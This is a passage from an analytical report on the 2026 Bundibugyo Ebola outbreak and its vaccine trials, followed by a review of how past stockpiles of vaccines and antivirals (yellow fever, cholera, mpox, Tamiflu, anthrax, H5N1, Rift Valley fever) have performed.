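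When Sudan virus returned to Uganda in 2025, more than 2,000 vaccine doses from the 2022 effort were already in Kampala. They had become an **investigational reserve**, a stock of unlicensed vaccine made in advance so that a trial can start as soon as an outbreak begins. Ugandan researchers also had a trial protocol and a trained team, and they vaccinated the first contacts on day 4.

Having doses ready therefore saved at least 70 days, far more than faster production could have. But neither trial could show whether its vaccine worked, because health workers ended both outbreaks before enough people had fallen ill. Researchers can only show that a candidate vaccine works if they test it in an outbreak that other measures have failed to stop. Sudan virus still had no licensed vaccine in 2026.

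### How Bundibugyo virus escaped the usual test

Nobody had made a reserve of vaccine against Bundibugyo virus. Scientists identified the virus in 2007, and it had caused only two outbreaks, so researchers gave priority to the more common Zaire virus, as Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains.

The makers of diagnostic tests had done the same. In Ebola outbreaks, health workers usually rely on GeneXpert, a machine small enough to use near patients. Its Ebola test detects Zaire virus but misses Bundibugyo. In 2026 the provincial laboratory in Bunia, a city in north-eastern DRC, ran its first samples through GeneXpert and got negative results. A broader test for filoviruses later found Bundibugyo in the same samples, according to *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), an update from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat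 (IPPS).

A false negative can do more harm than having no test, since a clinic may send an infectious patient home. It is hard to say how much delay the mistake caused. CEPI estimates that less than two weeks passed between the first case and the first report to the WHO, compared with about three months in West Africa in 2014 and one month for COVID-19. That estimate depends on having found the true first case, which is difficult in a conflict zone.

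Suitable tests remained scarce after scientists had identified the virus. Two weeks into the emergency, only one portable machine that could detect Bundibugyo was in use in the affected areas. Other samples had to travel to reference laboratories over bad roads and through areas of fighting, while patients waited and could infect others. Better tests came sooner than vaccines, and by day 100 the WHO had listed three tests for emergency use, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026).

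### From the emergency declaration to an efficacy trial

The table counts days from 17 May 2026, when the WHO declared an international emergency.

| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | −12 | The WHO receives the first report of cases |
| 15 May | −2 | The DRC declares an outbreak |
| 17 May | 0 | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| End of May | 14 | CEPI has awarded money to three vaccine developers |
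| 24 July | 68 | Oxford vaccinates its first volunteer, in Britain |
| 31 July | 75 | WHO advisers recommend a trial of Ervebo, the Zaire vaccine |
| 4 August | 79 | Moderna vaccinates its first volunteers, in Canada |
| 25 August | 100 | No vaccine has authorisation; two are in Phase 1 |
| 23 October | 159 | The Tumaini efficacy trial begins, with Ervebo |
| 30 November | 197 | Oxford's vaccine joins Tumaini |
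| 7 December | 204 | Moderna's vaccine joins Tumaini |

On day 15, no Bundibugyo vaccine was ready for use in people. The candidate with the best evidence, from the non-profit vaccine developer IAVI, uses rVSV, the same carrier virus as Ervebo. One dose had protected all the monkeys that received it before infection and 83% of those that received it afterwards. The studies were small, and some unvaccinated animals survived infection, so the true protection could be lower. IAVI had no stock of starting material for manufacturing, and WHO advisers expected clinical-grade doses to take seven to nine months.

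Oxford had published no animal results for its Bundibugyo vaccine but expected to have trial doses in two to three months. The Oxford Vaccine Group injected its first volunteer slightly sooner than that, on 24 July, less than eight weeks after making the forecast public. The Serum Institute's two-week production run helped.

CEPI set aside $50 million for Moderna's vaccine, $8.6 million for Oxford's and $3.2 million for IAVI's, according to pharmaphorum's *First trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine starts in UK*. IAVI's vaccine had the strongest animal evidence but got the least money. Its award covered early manufacturing steps, while Moderna's was also meant to pay for doses for large trials, which helps explain the gap. Still, spending a few million dollars on starting material for IAVI's vaccine before 2026 might have removed most of its delay.

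The epidemic grew throughout this period. On 26 August, just after day 100, there were 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). A later WHO update with the same title gives 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, and Epicentre's *Tumaini Trial Expanded with mRNA-1469, a Second Bundibugyo-Specific Vaccine Candidate* (2026) gives more than 12,700 cases and 6,330 deaths by 7 December.

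More than half of the confirmed cases came after day 100. A vaccine ready by then could still have prevented many cases, partly because the epidemic grew more slowly than COVID-19 did. After early August, the number of cases took about two months to double. From late August to early December, the DRC confirmed roughly 70 new cases a day, with no clear rise or fall. The daily count may have stayed steady partly because laboratories could test only a limited number of samples.

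### Speed compared with 2014 and 2020

CEPI measures the speed of vaccine development from the day the WHO first heard of an outbreak. By that measure, its Bundibugyo vaccines reached volunteers after 80 and 91 days. The table uses the same starting point for the earlier epidemics and also shows the number of days from the emergency declaration.

| Vaccine | Outbreak | Days from first report to first volunteer | Days from emergency declaration to first volunteer |
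|---|---|---|---|
| ChAd3 (viral vector) | Ebola, 2014 | 163 | 25 |
| Oxford's ChAdOx1 (viral vector) | COVID-19, 2020 | 114 | 84 |
| Oxford's ChAdOx1 (viral vector) | Bundibugyo, 2026 | 80 | 68 |
| Moderna (mRNA) | COVID-19, 2020 | 76 | 46 |
| Moderna (mRNA) | Bundibugyo, 2026 | 91 | 79 |

Measured from the first report, Oxford was 34 days faster than in 2020 and twice as fast as the developers of the 2014 vaccine, while Moderna was 15 days slower than in 2020. Measured from the emergency declaration, the 2014 response looks fastest, because the WHO waited 138 days to declare that emergency. The G7's version of the 100-day goal counts from the declaration, so a late declaration can make a slow response look fast.

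Oxford's improvement may not apply to all viral vectors. CanSino, a Chinese company, began human trials of an adenovirus vaccine against COVID-19 in the same week as Moderna, so it reached trials in 2020 about as fast as Oxford did in 2026.

Moderna's slower start is more surprising, since it had made billions of dollars' worth of vaccine in the meantime. The difference probably comes from preparation. Scientists identified the virus within about 11 days of the first report in both outbreaks, but in 2020 Moderna had the MERS work to build on. For Bundibugyo, CEPI acknowledges that there were no substantial earlier data from any of the fast platforms. Moderna's experience suggests that a fast platform does not make up for a lack of earlier work on the virus itself.

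Human trials of treatments advanced faster than those of vaccines. Fourteen weeks after the outbreak was declared, the PARTNERS trial had enrolled 200 patients. IPPS says no randomised trial of Ebola treatments has launched or recruited faster. The trial is testing remdesivir, an antiviral drug, and MBP134, a pair of antibodies that had protected monkeys against the Zaire, Sudan and Bundibugyo viruses. Because both drugs existed before the outbreak and neither was specific to one virus species, researchers could start giving them to patients right away, much as Rwandan doctors had done when they gave Sabin's vaccine to health workers.

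### The stockpiled vaccine against the wrong species

Ervebo is a direct test of how much a stockpile can help against a close relative of the virus it was bought for. The vaccine works well against Zaire virus, and hundreds of thousands of people have received it. When Zaire virus broke out in the DRC's Kasai province in September 2025, health workers began giving Ervebo ten days after the declaration. In the 2026 outbreak of a related virus, the first trial participant received it on day 159.

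Most of the wait came from doubt about whether Ervebo would work against Bundibugyo virus. The vaccine carries the surface protein of Zaire virus, which differs from Bundibugyo's. On 28 May the WHO (2026) advised against using Ervebo outside research, because the evidence of cross-protection came mainly from small monkey studies and laboratory tests, and the results were inconsistent.

In June, experts from one of the WHO's research consortia reviewed seven studies. Their report, Filovirus CORC (2026), concludes that Ervebo produces antibodies that recognise Bundibugyo, but at about a tenth of the level against Zaire virus, or less. CIDRAP's *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus* reports that a later study of 179 vaccinated West Africans found an eightfold gap three months after the injection. Nobody knows what level is enough to protect people, because Bundibugyo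 has no established immune marker. More antibody studies could not settle this, and the June reviewers said there was no value in new trials that only measured immune responses.

They suggested a cheaper method. More than 300,000 people in the affected regions had received Ervebo in earlier campaigns. If it gave some protection against Bundibugyo, researchers should find that a smaller share of patients had been vaccinated than of similar people who had stayed well. The two groups would need careful matching, because many of the vaccinated people were health workers, who meet the virus more often, and some had been vaccinated more than five years earlier. CEPI later gave $4.17 million to four studies of blood from people who had already received Zaire vaccines, according to *New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses* (2026). Those studies measure antibodies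 rather than protection against disease.

On 31 July the WHO's advisers on candidate vaccines reversed their May position and recommended a Phase 3 trial of Ervebo. Aletihad's *WHO urges Ervebo vaccine trial in DR Congo Ebola outbreak* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes the main new evidence. Three of four vaccinated monkeys survived infection with Bundibugyo, compared with one of four unvaccinated monkeys. In an unpublished study, a research version of the vaccine protected every ferret that received it, while all the unvaccinated ferrets died.

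The monkey result is weak on its own. If the vaccine did nothing and four of the eight animals would have survived anyway, at least three of the survivors would be in the vaccinated group 24% of the time by chance. The ferret result is much clearer, but ferrets are a less reliable guide to human disease than monkeys. The advisers warned that Ervebo might prevent deaths without doing much to prevent illness or spread. One of them did not support prioritising the trial, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*.

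Supplying the doses was comparatively easy. The DRC applied to the global Ebola stockpile in the second week of August, and the group that manages it released 70,000 doses the following Monday. The WHO (2026) announced that 20,000 of these were for the trial and 50,000 were for health workers and others on the front line. The first shipment had reached the DRC by 25 August, about two months before the trial began.

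Some researchers wanted to move faster. *Reconsidering the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccine during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (2026), a letter, cited antibody data from 1,081 vaccinated people in the DRC and argued for giving Ervebo to carefully chosen high-risk groups while measuring its effect. On 14 August, Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, similarly recommended a trial among patients' contacts and "compassionate use" for frontline workers under a study protocol. On 31 August, the WHO (2026) repeated that the evidence was insufficient and that all use should stay within research.

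Supporters of wider use argue that the vaccine has a good safety record and the disease kills about half of confirmed patients, so even modest protection would save many lives. Opponents argue that it might give health workers false confidence. A visible failure could also make communities distrust the next vaccine, and CEPI is especially worried about the effect on Bundibugyo-specific vaccines. The WHO's position on general use seems right. The late start of the trial is harder to defend, since researchers had reported in 2011 that a Zaire vaccine could protect some monkeys against Bundibugyo. Someone could have repeated that experiment with more animals at any time in the next 15 years.

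The stockpiled vaccine entered the efficacy trial only 38 days before Oxford's new one. Tumaini has not yet reported whether either vaccine works.

### Ring vaccination and the Tumaini trial

Ebola spreads through contact with bodily fluids, mostly to people caring for the sick or preparing the dead for burial, so health workers can often predict who is at risk. In ring vaccination, they find a confirmed patient, list that person's contacts and usually the contacts of those contacts, and offer the vaccine to all of them. If most accept in time, the virus stops spreading. Ring vaccination takes far fewer doses than vaccinating a whole province.

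The same method can test a vaccine. In Guinea in 2015, researchers randomly assigned rings to receive Ervebo either immediately or three weeks later. From the tenth day onwards, 16 people in the delayed rings fell ill, but none of those who had been vaccinated immediately did. Because the researchers enrolled people who had probably been exposed to the virus, they needed only several thousand participants, many fewer than a trial in the general population would have needed.

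Tumaini is a platform trial, which tests several vaccines under one protocol with the same staff and laboratories. The DRC's national biomedical research institute (INRB) and the University of Antwerp run the trial, which enrols contacts of confirmed patients around Bunia. A new vaccine can be added by amending the protocol, so its developer does not have to set up a separate trial. Oxford's vaccine was in use 26 days after the WHO announced its advisers' recommendation in *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026).

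It is unclear exactly when the Tumaini trial began. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) gives 26 October, but the article is dated 23 October. According to EconoTimes' *DR Congo Opens Tumaini Trial to Test Ebola Vaccines Against Bundibugyo* (2026), the WHO's director-general said on 23 October that participants had already received injections, so the trial probably began by that date.

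Gavi reports that the trial measures whether the vaccines prevent severe disease or death. This measure suits Ervebo, which may do no more than that. A good result would show that vaccination can save lives, but not that it can stop the epidemic, because vaccinated people might still pass the virus on.

Ring vaccination also works best with vaccines that act quickly. Symptoms of Ebola appear 2 to 21 days after infection, so some contacts are already infected when vaccinators reach them. In June IPPS expected Oxford's vaccine to need two doses for the best protection, based on work with a related Marburg vaccine, and doubted that a two-dose schedule would suit people who had already been exposed. The vaccine may work better in health workers, who can complete both doses before exposure, so it could still be useful in hospitals even if Tumaini finds only weak protection among contacts.

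### What caused the delays

Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine took longer at each stage than CEPI's plan allows. An efficacy trial began on day 197, when the vaccine had not yet been authorised.

| Stage | Days taken | CEPI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| From the emergency declaration to the first volunteer | 68 | 30 |
| From the first volunteer to the WHO advisers' recommendation | 103 | 60 |
| From the recommendation to the first dose in Tumaini | 26 | 10 (filing and authorisation) |

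The longest stage came after manufacturing was complete. Several causes of delay overlapped during those months, so the number of days due to each cannot be determined, but the evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

**Science.** Developers had to generate animal data on Bundibugyo that they could have gathered years earlier. With no immune marker, regulators also had little basis for authorising a vaccine on Phase 1 results alone. CEPI says it remains "unable to rapidly measure an immune response". This gap probably mattered more than any other to the 100-day goal. The disease was clearly serious enough to meet CEPI's condition, and the Serum Institute has now made about 620,000 doses, but no regulator has authorised a Bundibugyo-specific vaccine for health workers.

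Paperwork delayed shipments of survivors' blood across borders. Few laboratories can infect monkeys with Ebola viruses, and they did not have the capacity for every study, so the June reviewers had to weigh another monkey study of Ervebo against tests of the new vaccines and treatments.

**Trials.** An efficacy trial needs a sponsor, the organisation that takes legal responsibility for it. Researchers already had a protocol for testing filovirus vaccines, but the WHO would no longer sponsor the trial, and on 9 June the reviewers called the lack of a replacement a critical issue. By 13 October Tumaini had still not received ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). This is the clearest case of avoidable delay, because Ervebo was in the country, its safety was well known and new patients were arriving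 every day.

CEPI awarded its first contracts quickly, and its published record does not show that a lack of funds delayed the early trials. At day 100, however, it warned that it needed another $128 million to avoid delays in the late-stage trials. For the wider response, African and international health agencies had received $333 million of the $518 million they had requested by late August, or about 64%. Some of the missing money would have paid for contact tracing and safe burials, which could have slowed the epidemic immediately.

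**Conflict and contact tracing.** Armed groups operate in parts of the affected region, and attackers have struck several treatment centres. In the eight weeks to early December, health workers followed up 79–84% of known contacts each week, against a target of 95%. The WHO attributes the shortfall to insecurity, poor transport and mobile networks, displacement and fear. The true share is lower, because these figures leave out contacts whom nobody listed. Conflict also slows a ring trial, because researchers cannot enrol people they cannot find or safely visit.

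### CEPI's account and other readings

CEPI published its own assessment on day 100. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland describe the early vaccine work as proof that preparation is worthwhile. They acknowledge that the faster pace had not changed the course of the epidemic, and that surveillance and contact tracing were "far from robust enough to support any effective vaccine rollout". They conclude that the 100 Days Mission is "within reach" if governments invest more.

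That month, Paul Hunter, an academic not involved in the vaccine programme, pointed out in allAfrica's *Can a Vaccine Built for One Ebola Virus Stop Another?* (2026) that vaccination had so far played no role in controlling the outbreak, and that neither of the new vaccines was being tested in Africa. Control depended entirely on finding cases, tracing contacts, isolating patients and earning people's trust, all of which the fighting made harder. The WHO's later reports from the DRC describe much the same problems.

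These accounts mostly agree on the facts but use different measures of success. CEPI's favourite is the time to the first Phase 1 volunteer, the stage where its platforms and contracts help most. The response was good by that measure, but it clearly failed to meet the Mission's own goal of having a vaccine ready for first authorisation by day 100. Even CEPI's slowest scenario, for a virus with no useful earlier data, has a vaccine authorised within 230 days. Meeting that deadline for Bundibugyo, counting from the emergency declaration, would require a regulator to authorise a vaccine by 2 January 2027, about a month after the first Bundibugyo-specific vaccine entered its efficacy trial.

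CEPI is right that more preparation would have helped, and Uganda's start of a vaccine trial within four days in 2025 is good evidence. But CEPI's appeal for more investment covers very different things. Finished doses of IAVI's vaccine, a trial with a sponsor and approval already in place, and portable tests for every known ebolavirus would each have removed a delay that occurred in 2026. Faster production would have saved little time. Even with a vaccine authorised on day 100, teams would still have had to reach the contacts of each new patient, and they were losing track of about one known contact in five in the region.

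## What stockpiles against named threats have achieved

Health agencies have kept international vaccine stocks for emergencies since 1997, and many governments store drugs and vaccines against pandemic flu or bioterrorism. Some of these stocks have saved a great many lives. Others expired unused, in one case a few years before people needed them.

### How a stockpile works

In the United States, security officials first assess which agents could endanger the whole population, and the health department then decides which products to hold and how many. BARDA often pays for the development and the first purchases. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, stores and replaces the products.

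The International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision (ICG) sets the size and composition of the international stocks, according to the WHO, and Gavi pays for them. The ICG's members are the WHO, UNICEF, Médecins Sans Frontières and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. A country with an outbreak applies for doses, and the ICG aims to decide within about two working days. Poorer countries get the vaccine free, while richer ones reimburse the cost.

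UNICEF's *Global emergency vaccine stockpiles* explains that ordinary buying would not lead manufacturers to make these vaccines, because demand comes in sporadic peaks, profits are low, and expanding production after a shortage begins can take years. A standing order gives manufacturers a reason to keep producing.

After buying a stockpile, the owner must pay for refrigeration, security, testing, transport and staff, and replace the stock when it expires. If a vaccine lasts three years, keeping 30 million doses means buying about 10 million a year, even if none are used.

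Rotation can avoid much of that waste. Hospitals use common antibiotics every day, so a supplier can hold a reserve, sell the oldest boxes to hospitals and replace them. This does not work for anthrax vaccine, which hardly anyone except governments buys. Officials can also test old batches and extend their expiry dates, though this suits tablets better than vaccines.

### Emergency stocks of yellow fever, cholera and meningitis vaccine

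The ICG's three oldest stocks have been used the most. The table combines the number of doses shipped from them by October 2022 with estimates from *Estimating the historical impact of outbreak response immunisation programmes across 210 outbreaks*, a 2025 modelling study by Gavi and the Burnet Institute in Melbourne. The percentages come from *Emergency vaccinations cut outbreak deaths by nearly 60%, study finds* (Geddes, 2025).

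| Vaccine | Stock began | Doses shipped | Deaths averted by emergency vaccination, 2000–2023 | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever | 2001 | About 99 million, to 20 countries | 300,000 | 99% |
| Cholera | 2013 | Almost 73 million, to 23 countries | 5,215 | 36% |
| Meningitis | 1997 | Almost 64 million, to 21 countries | 1,599 | 28% |

The yellow fever stock began after a global shortage in 2000. According to WHO's *Yellow fever vaccines stockpiles*, it held 2 million doses at first and has had a target of 6 million since 2016. It has shipped more than sixteen times that target. Because outbreaks are so frequent, few doses need to sit until they expire. All 6 million were available in mid-June 2026, according to UNICEF's *2026 Yellow Fever Emergency Stockpile* (2026).

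The modellers simulated each outbreak with and without emergency vaccination. Across the five diseases they studied, which also included measles and Ebola, vaccination averted 327,000 deaths and $31.7 billion in economic costs. Yellow fever accounts for 92% of the averted deaths and 97% of the averted costs, so the totals depend heavily on how large unchecked yellow fever outbreaks grow in the model. The totals also include the effect of doses from outside the ICG stocks. Two of the authors work for Gavi, which has an interest in the result. Still, a single injection gives nearly everyone lasting protection against yellow fever, so a large effect is plausible.

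Cholera is harder to control with a stockpile. One dose gives only moderate protection, and people go on drinking contaminated water. The stock grew from 2 million doses in 2013 to 36 million in 2023, according to Health Policy Watch, but demand grew faster. In October 2022 the ICG suspended the standard two-dose course and gave people one dose each, VaccineNation reported. Preventive campaigns stopped too. By 2024 the stock was empty and new doses went straight to outbreaks. Only one company, EuBiologics in South Korea, was making the vaccine.

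EconoTimes' *WHO Says 2030 Cholera Target Remains Achievable After 7,870 Deaths* (2026) reports that preventive cholera vaccination restarted in Mozambique in 2026 after a gap of more than three years. The 7,870 deaths reported for 2025 were the most since 1999 (WHO, 2026). War and unsafe water probably explain more of these deaths than the vaccine shortage does. But the stockpile had a single supplier and no spare production capacity, so it could not expand as cholera spread.

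Stockpiling a vaccine does not guarantee a quick response either. Delport, Muellenmeister and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks* that, since 2000, emergency vaccination had begun on average about 75 days after the start of an outbreak for meningitis and 105 days for cholera and yellow fever. Those waits are close to what the 100 Days Mission allows for making a new vaccine, although the mission starts counting later, when someone recognises the threat.

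Much of the wait comes before the ICG receives a request, while health workers notice the outbreak and laboratories confirm it. More comes afterwards, while local teams organise refrigeration and vaccinators. In the model, starting vaccination within 15 days would prevent 80% of the cholera cases that occur with a 105-day wait, and 35% of the meningitis cases that occur with a 75-day wait. For yellow fever, the reduction in cases ranges from zero to 35%, depending mainly on how many people are already immune and how well local mosquitoes spread the virus. The simulations used an invented population of 50,000, so they are more reliable for comparing how much speed helps with each disease than for estimating exactly how many cases it would prevent.

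### Smallpox vaccine and the 2022 mpox outbreak

The United States bought the vaccine Jynneos in case someone released smallpox. It also works against mpox, because the two viruses are closely related and antibodies against one also bind to the other. When mpox spread internationally in May 2022, the country should have been unusually well prepared.

The US stockpile had about 2,400 usable doses of monkeypox vaccine, enough for 1,200 people. Some 28 million doses had passed their three-year expiry date by 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which cites The New York Times. ASCP's *Nearly 20M Doses Of Monkeypox Vaccine Reportedly Expired In US Before Outbreak* (2022) draws on the same newspaper report but gives 20 million. The 20 million may be the number held at one time, and the 28 million the total that expired.

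Officials did not replace the old vaccine doses because they put the money into a freeze-dried version that would last longer, which made sense for a disease that no longer existed in nature. But the new version was still waiting for FDA approval years later, and nobody had kept a moderate supply of the old one to cover the gap. Becker's Hospital Review's *Delivery issues curb monkeypox vaccine supply* also mentions budget restrictions.

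The government also owned more than 100 million doses of ACAM2000, an older smallpox vaccine. ACAM2000 contains a live virus that multiplies in the body and can cause serious illness in people with weak immune systems. Many of the men at highest risk of mpox had HIV, so the stock was almost useless to them.

Fortune (2022) reported that the government had distributed only 9,000 doses of Jynneos by 28 June. New York and Washington opened vaccination sites that month, and both ran out of doses on the first day. The FDA had to clear the manufacturer's plant in Denmark before more could arrive. In August it let clinics inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin, which stretched the supply up to fivefold. The government ordered 5 million more doses in July and held nearly 7 million by mid-2023, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. The American outbreak had largely faded by then.

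In the main American studies, two doses of the vaccine cut the risk of mpox by between 66% and 89%. A vaccine bought for smallpox therefore also protected people against mpox, and in that sense the stockpile provided a small amount of general capacity against poxviruses.

Doctors could use Jynneos against mpox in 2022 without waiting for a trial because the FDA had licensed it against both smallpox and mpox in 2019, based on animal experiments and measurements of human immune responses. Nobody had established whether Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo virus before that virus spread in 2026. Owners of other stockpiles could likewise test their vaccines against the target's closest relatives while there is no outbreak, which would cost little compared with the stock itself.

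### Tamiflu and the trial data that buyers had not seen

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, blocks an enzyme that newly made flu viruses need to leave an infected cell. The enzyme is similar in most flu strains, so governments could buy the drug without knowing which strain would cause the next pandemic. Dozens did so in the 2000s because they feared H5N1 bird flu. Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013, and wrote off £74 million worth because hospitals and clinics had kept poor records of how they stored it.

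The purchases were based partly on a claim that Tamiflu reduced serious complications. In 2009 researchers at Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found that most of the trials behind this claim had never been published in full. Roche released the complete trial reports in 2013 after a long public campaign.

Tom Jefferson and colleagues reviewed flu antivirals, including Tamiflu, for Cochrane in 2014. In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that the drug prevented pneumonia. It caused vomiting in about one extra patient in 22. Taken before infection, it cut the risk of flu with symptoms by about half.

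A reanalysis in *The Lancet* the following year, with funding from Roche, was more favourable. Joanna Dobson and colleagues concentrated on patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, while the Cochrane team counted everyone who had joined the trials. Among the confirmed patients, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo. Dobson's approach gives a better measure of the drug's effect on flu, but in a pandemic doctors would give it to people who seem to have flu, and Cochrane's approach better reflects the results of doing that.

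Neither analysis can show whether Tamiflu would save lives in a severe pandemic, because the trials mostly enrolled healthy people with ordinary flu, and hardly any of them died. In a study of some 29,000 hospital patients from the 2009 pandemic, those given this class of drugs were less likely to die, especially if they were treated early. But doctors chose whom to treat, so the treated patients may have differed from the untreated ones in other ways, and Roche paid for this study too.

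Resistance was another risk. By the winter of 2008–09, almost all seasonal H1N1 viruses in the United States had a mutation that made Tamiflu ineffective. The pandemic strain that replaced them a few months later happened to be susceptible. Buying a modest stock was a defensible gamble when there was no vaccine, but governments made it a worse one by spending hundreds of millions without first insisting on the trial reports, which they were in a strong position to demand.

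### Anthrax vaccine and its single supplier

After anthrax spores posted to American politicians and journalists killed five people in 2001, the US government built up a large stock of anthrax vaccine. The only licensed vaccine was made by Emergent BioSolutions, whose Baltimore plant later ruined large amounts of COVID-19 vaccine.

In 2011 Emergent won a five-year contract worth up to $1.25 billion for 44.75 million doses of anthrax vaccine, or about $28 a dose (Powers, 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*). People exposed to spores need three doses along with antibiotics, so the order would have covered about 15 million people. When the contract ended, the government pledged up to $1.1 billion more to keep the stock fresh (Fitzhugh, 2016, *U.S. federal agencies pledge up to $1.1B*).

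The 2011 contract alone averaged $250 million a year if the government bought every dose, and the whole Strategic National Stockpile had an annual budget of about $500 million. This fits a New York Times finding that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the budget for most of a decade. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* reports that the journalists used more than 40,000 pages of documents and over 60 interviews. They concluded that the financial interests of a few companies, Emergent above all, had largely driven what the stockpile bought. Officials were supposed to buy what would save the most lives.

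The arrangement was hard for the government to leave because Emergent had few other customers for the vaccine, so a big cut in orders might have closed the only factory. The government had tried to create a competitor in 2004 by giving a small company called VaxGen an $877.5 million contract for a newer vaccine. It cancelled the contract two years later, when VaxGen missed a deadline to start a trial, and Emergent then bought the rights to VaxGen's vaccine.

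Stockpiling some anthrax vaccine is reasonable, because an attack would leave no time to make it and spores can survive in the lungs for weeks after a course of antibiotics ends. Spending half the budget on it is much harder to justify. The government had given out tens of millions of respirator masks from the stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. Masks would have helped against any airborne disease, but no single company depended on the government to keep buying them.

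### H5N1 vaccine, stored before a pandemic

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat notes that H5N1 has infected poultry and dairy cattle in the United States, with sporadic human cases. The virus does not yet spread easily between people. If it evolves to do so, the pandemic strain will differ from today's viruses in ways nobody can predict exactly. Governments therefore store vaccine against existing H5 strains in the hope that it will match the pandemic strain closely enough to protect people.

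The United States keeps much of its flu vaccine supply as bulk antigen, with the adjuvant stored separately. The slowest part of production, growing the virus in eggs and purifying it, takes months and is already done, but a factory still has to fill the vials. In May 2024 the government ordered 4.8 million doses from its bulk supplies. Each person needs two doses, so the order would cover 2.4 million people, or less than 1% of Americans. It could protect farm workers and some hospital staff while companies made a vaccine against the pandemic strain.

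Earlier H5N1 vaccines were weak. The first one licensed in America, in 2007, required two doses of 90 micrograms, each six times what a seasonal flu shot contains per strain, yet only 45% of volunteers reached the target antibody level. With a good adjuvant, manufacturers later got strong responses from 3.75 micrograms, so the same quantity of antigen could make 24 times as many doses. Adjuvants can also widen protection. In 2024 Surender Khurana and colleagues at the FDA reported that older H5N1 vaccines with adjuvants produced antibodies in many people against the strain then spreading in animals.

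The stock cannot help if another type of flu arrives first, as happened in 2009, when the pandemic virus was an H1N1. Some of the preparation was still useful. European regulators had already reviewed model vaccines containing H5N1, so companies could swap in the new strain and submit only the additional data. The regulators authorised two such vaccines in September 2009, about five months after scientists identified the virus. One of them, Pandemrix, turned out to raise the risk of narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. The earlier H5N1 trials had been too small to detect this risk.

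### The Rift Valley fever reserve

Rift Valley fever is a mosquito-borne disease that mainly affects livestock. Most human cases are mild, but some cause severe bleeding or inflammation of the brain. There is no licensed vaccine for people. In January 2026 CEPI announced a reserve of up to 100,000 doses of Oxford's ChAdOx1 candidate vaccine (*Oxford University enters into licensing arrangement with Serum Institute of India*). CEPI would pay the Serum Institute up to $3.5 million for the reserve, or $35 a dose if both limits are reached. About 10,000 doses were for a possible trial in areas with cases, and the rest were for future outbreaks.

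The institute's 16-day production run had already yielded 12,000 filled and labelled vials. But Pandemic PACT's *OUTBREAK* records that Senegal had declared its outbreak on 21 September 2025, and researchers did not meet to discuss a shared trial protocol until 31 October. When CEPI announced the reserve on day 114, Senegal and Mauritania had reported more than 610 cases and 47 deaths, and the trial was still only a possibility.

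For the next outbreak, the reserve removes the wait for manufacturing and filling. Uganda's four-day start against Sudan virus in 2025 shows how much time that can save when a protocol and a team are also ready. Researchers must still prove that the vaccine works, and doctors cannot use unlicensed doses in an ordinary vaccination campaign. Proof may be harder to get than for Ebola, because people catch Rift Valley fever from animals and mosquitoes, not from one another. Researchers therefore cannot find likely cases by following a patient's contacts. They would have to vaccinate herders in places where the virus might appear, and wait. The doses age in the meantime, and someone has to pay to replace them.

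### A global stock of mpox vaccine

Poorer countries got very little mpox vaccine in 2022. Gavi's board did not approve a global stockpile until June 2024, on condition that the WHO listed a suitable vaccine and that donors paid, according to Gavi. When the WHO declared a second mpox emergency two months later, it had still not given any mpox vaccine prequalification, the approval that international buyers rely on (Joi, 2025, *How a new global vaccine stockpile will help*). It prequalified Jynneos in September 2024, five years after the FDA had licensed it. Doses of a working vaccine had existed, but international agencies could not buy them because the WHO review was missing.

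The global mpox vaccine stockpile launched on 27 August 2026, managed by the ICG and funded by Gavi (Gavi, 2026). Stored doses should remove the delay of finding money and negotiating a purchase during each outbreak, and should give the manufacturer steadier demand. The stockpile's size had not been announced by early September, according to Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026).

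In late October the manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, committed 225,000 doses, a third of them as a donation, but gave no delivery date, according to EconoTimes' *Bavarian Nordic Commits 225,000 Mpox Vaccine Doses to Global Reserve*. At two doses each, that is enough for 112,500 people. Gavi and its partners delivered 1.23 million doses to African countries in the year after September 2024, so a comparable epidemic would use up the 225,000 doses in about ten weeks. The stockpile can start vaccination, but the ICG will need a manufacturer that can refill it quickly, and health workers will still have to find the people at risk.

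## When response capacity does better than a stockpile: a worked comparison

Military planners had to choose between preparing for named threats and building general capacity long before vaccine funders did. From the 1960s the US defence department sized its forces against one or two imagined wars, specifying the enemy, the warning time and the order of events. Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) calls this a shortcut that worked while the Soviet Union was the main enemy, because it was a threat worldwide and in every kind of warfare. After the cold war, planners imagined wars against Iraq and North Korea, and came to treat these examples as forecasts.

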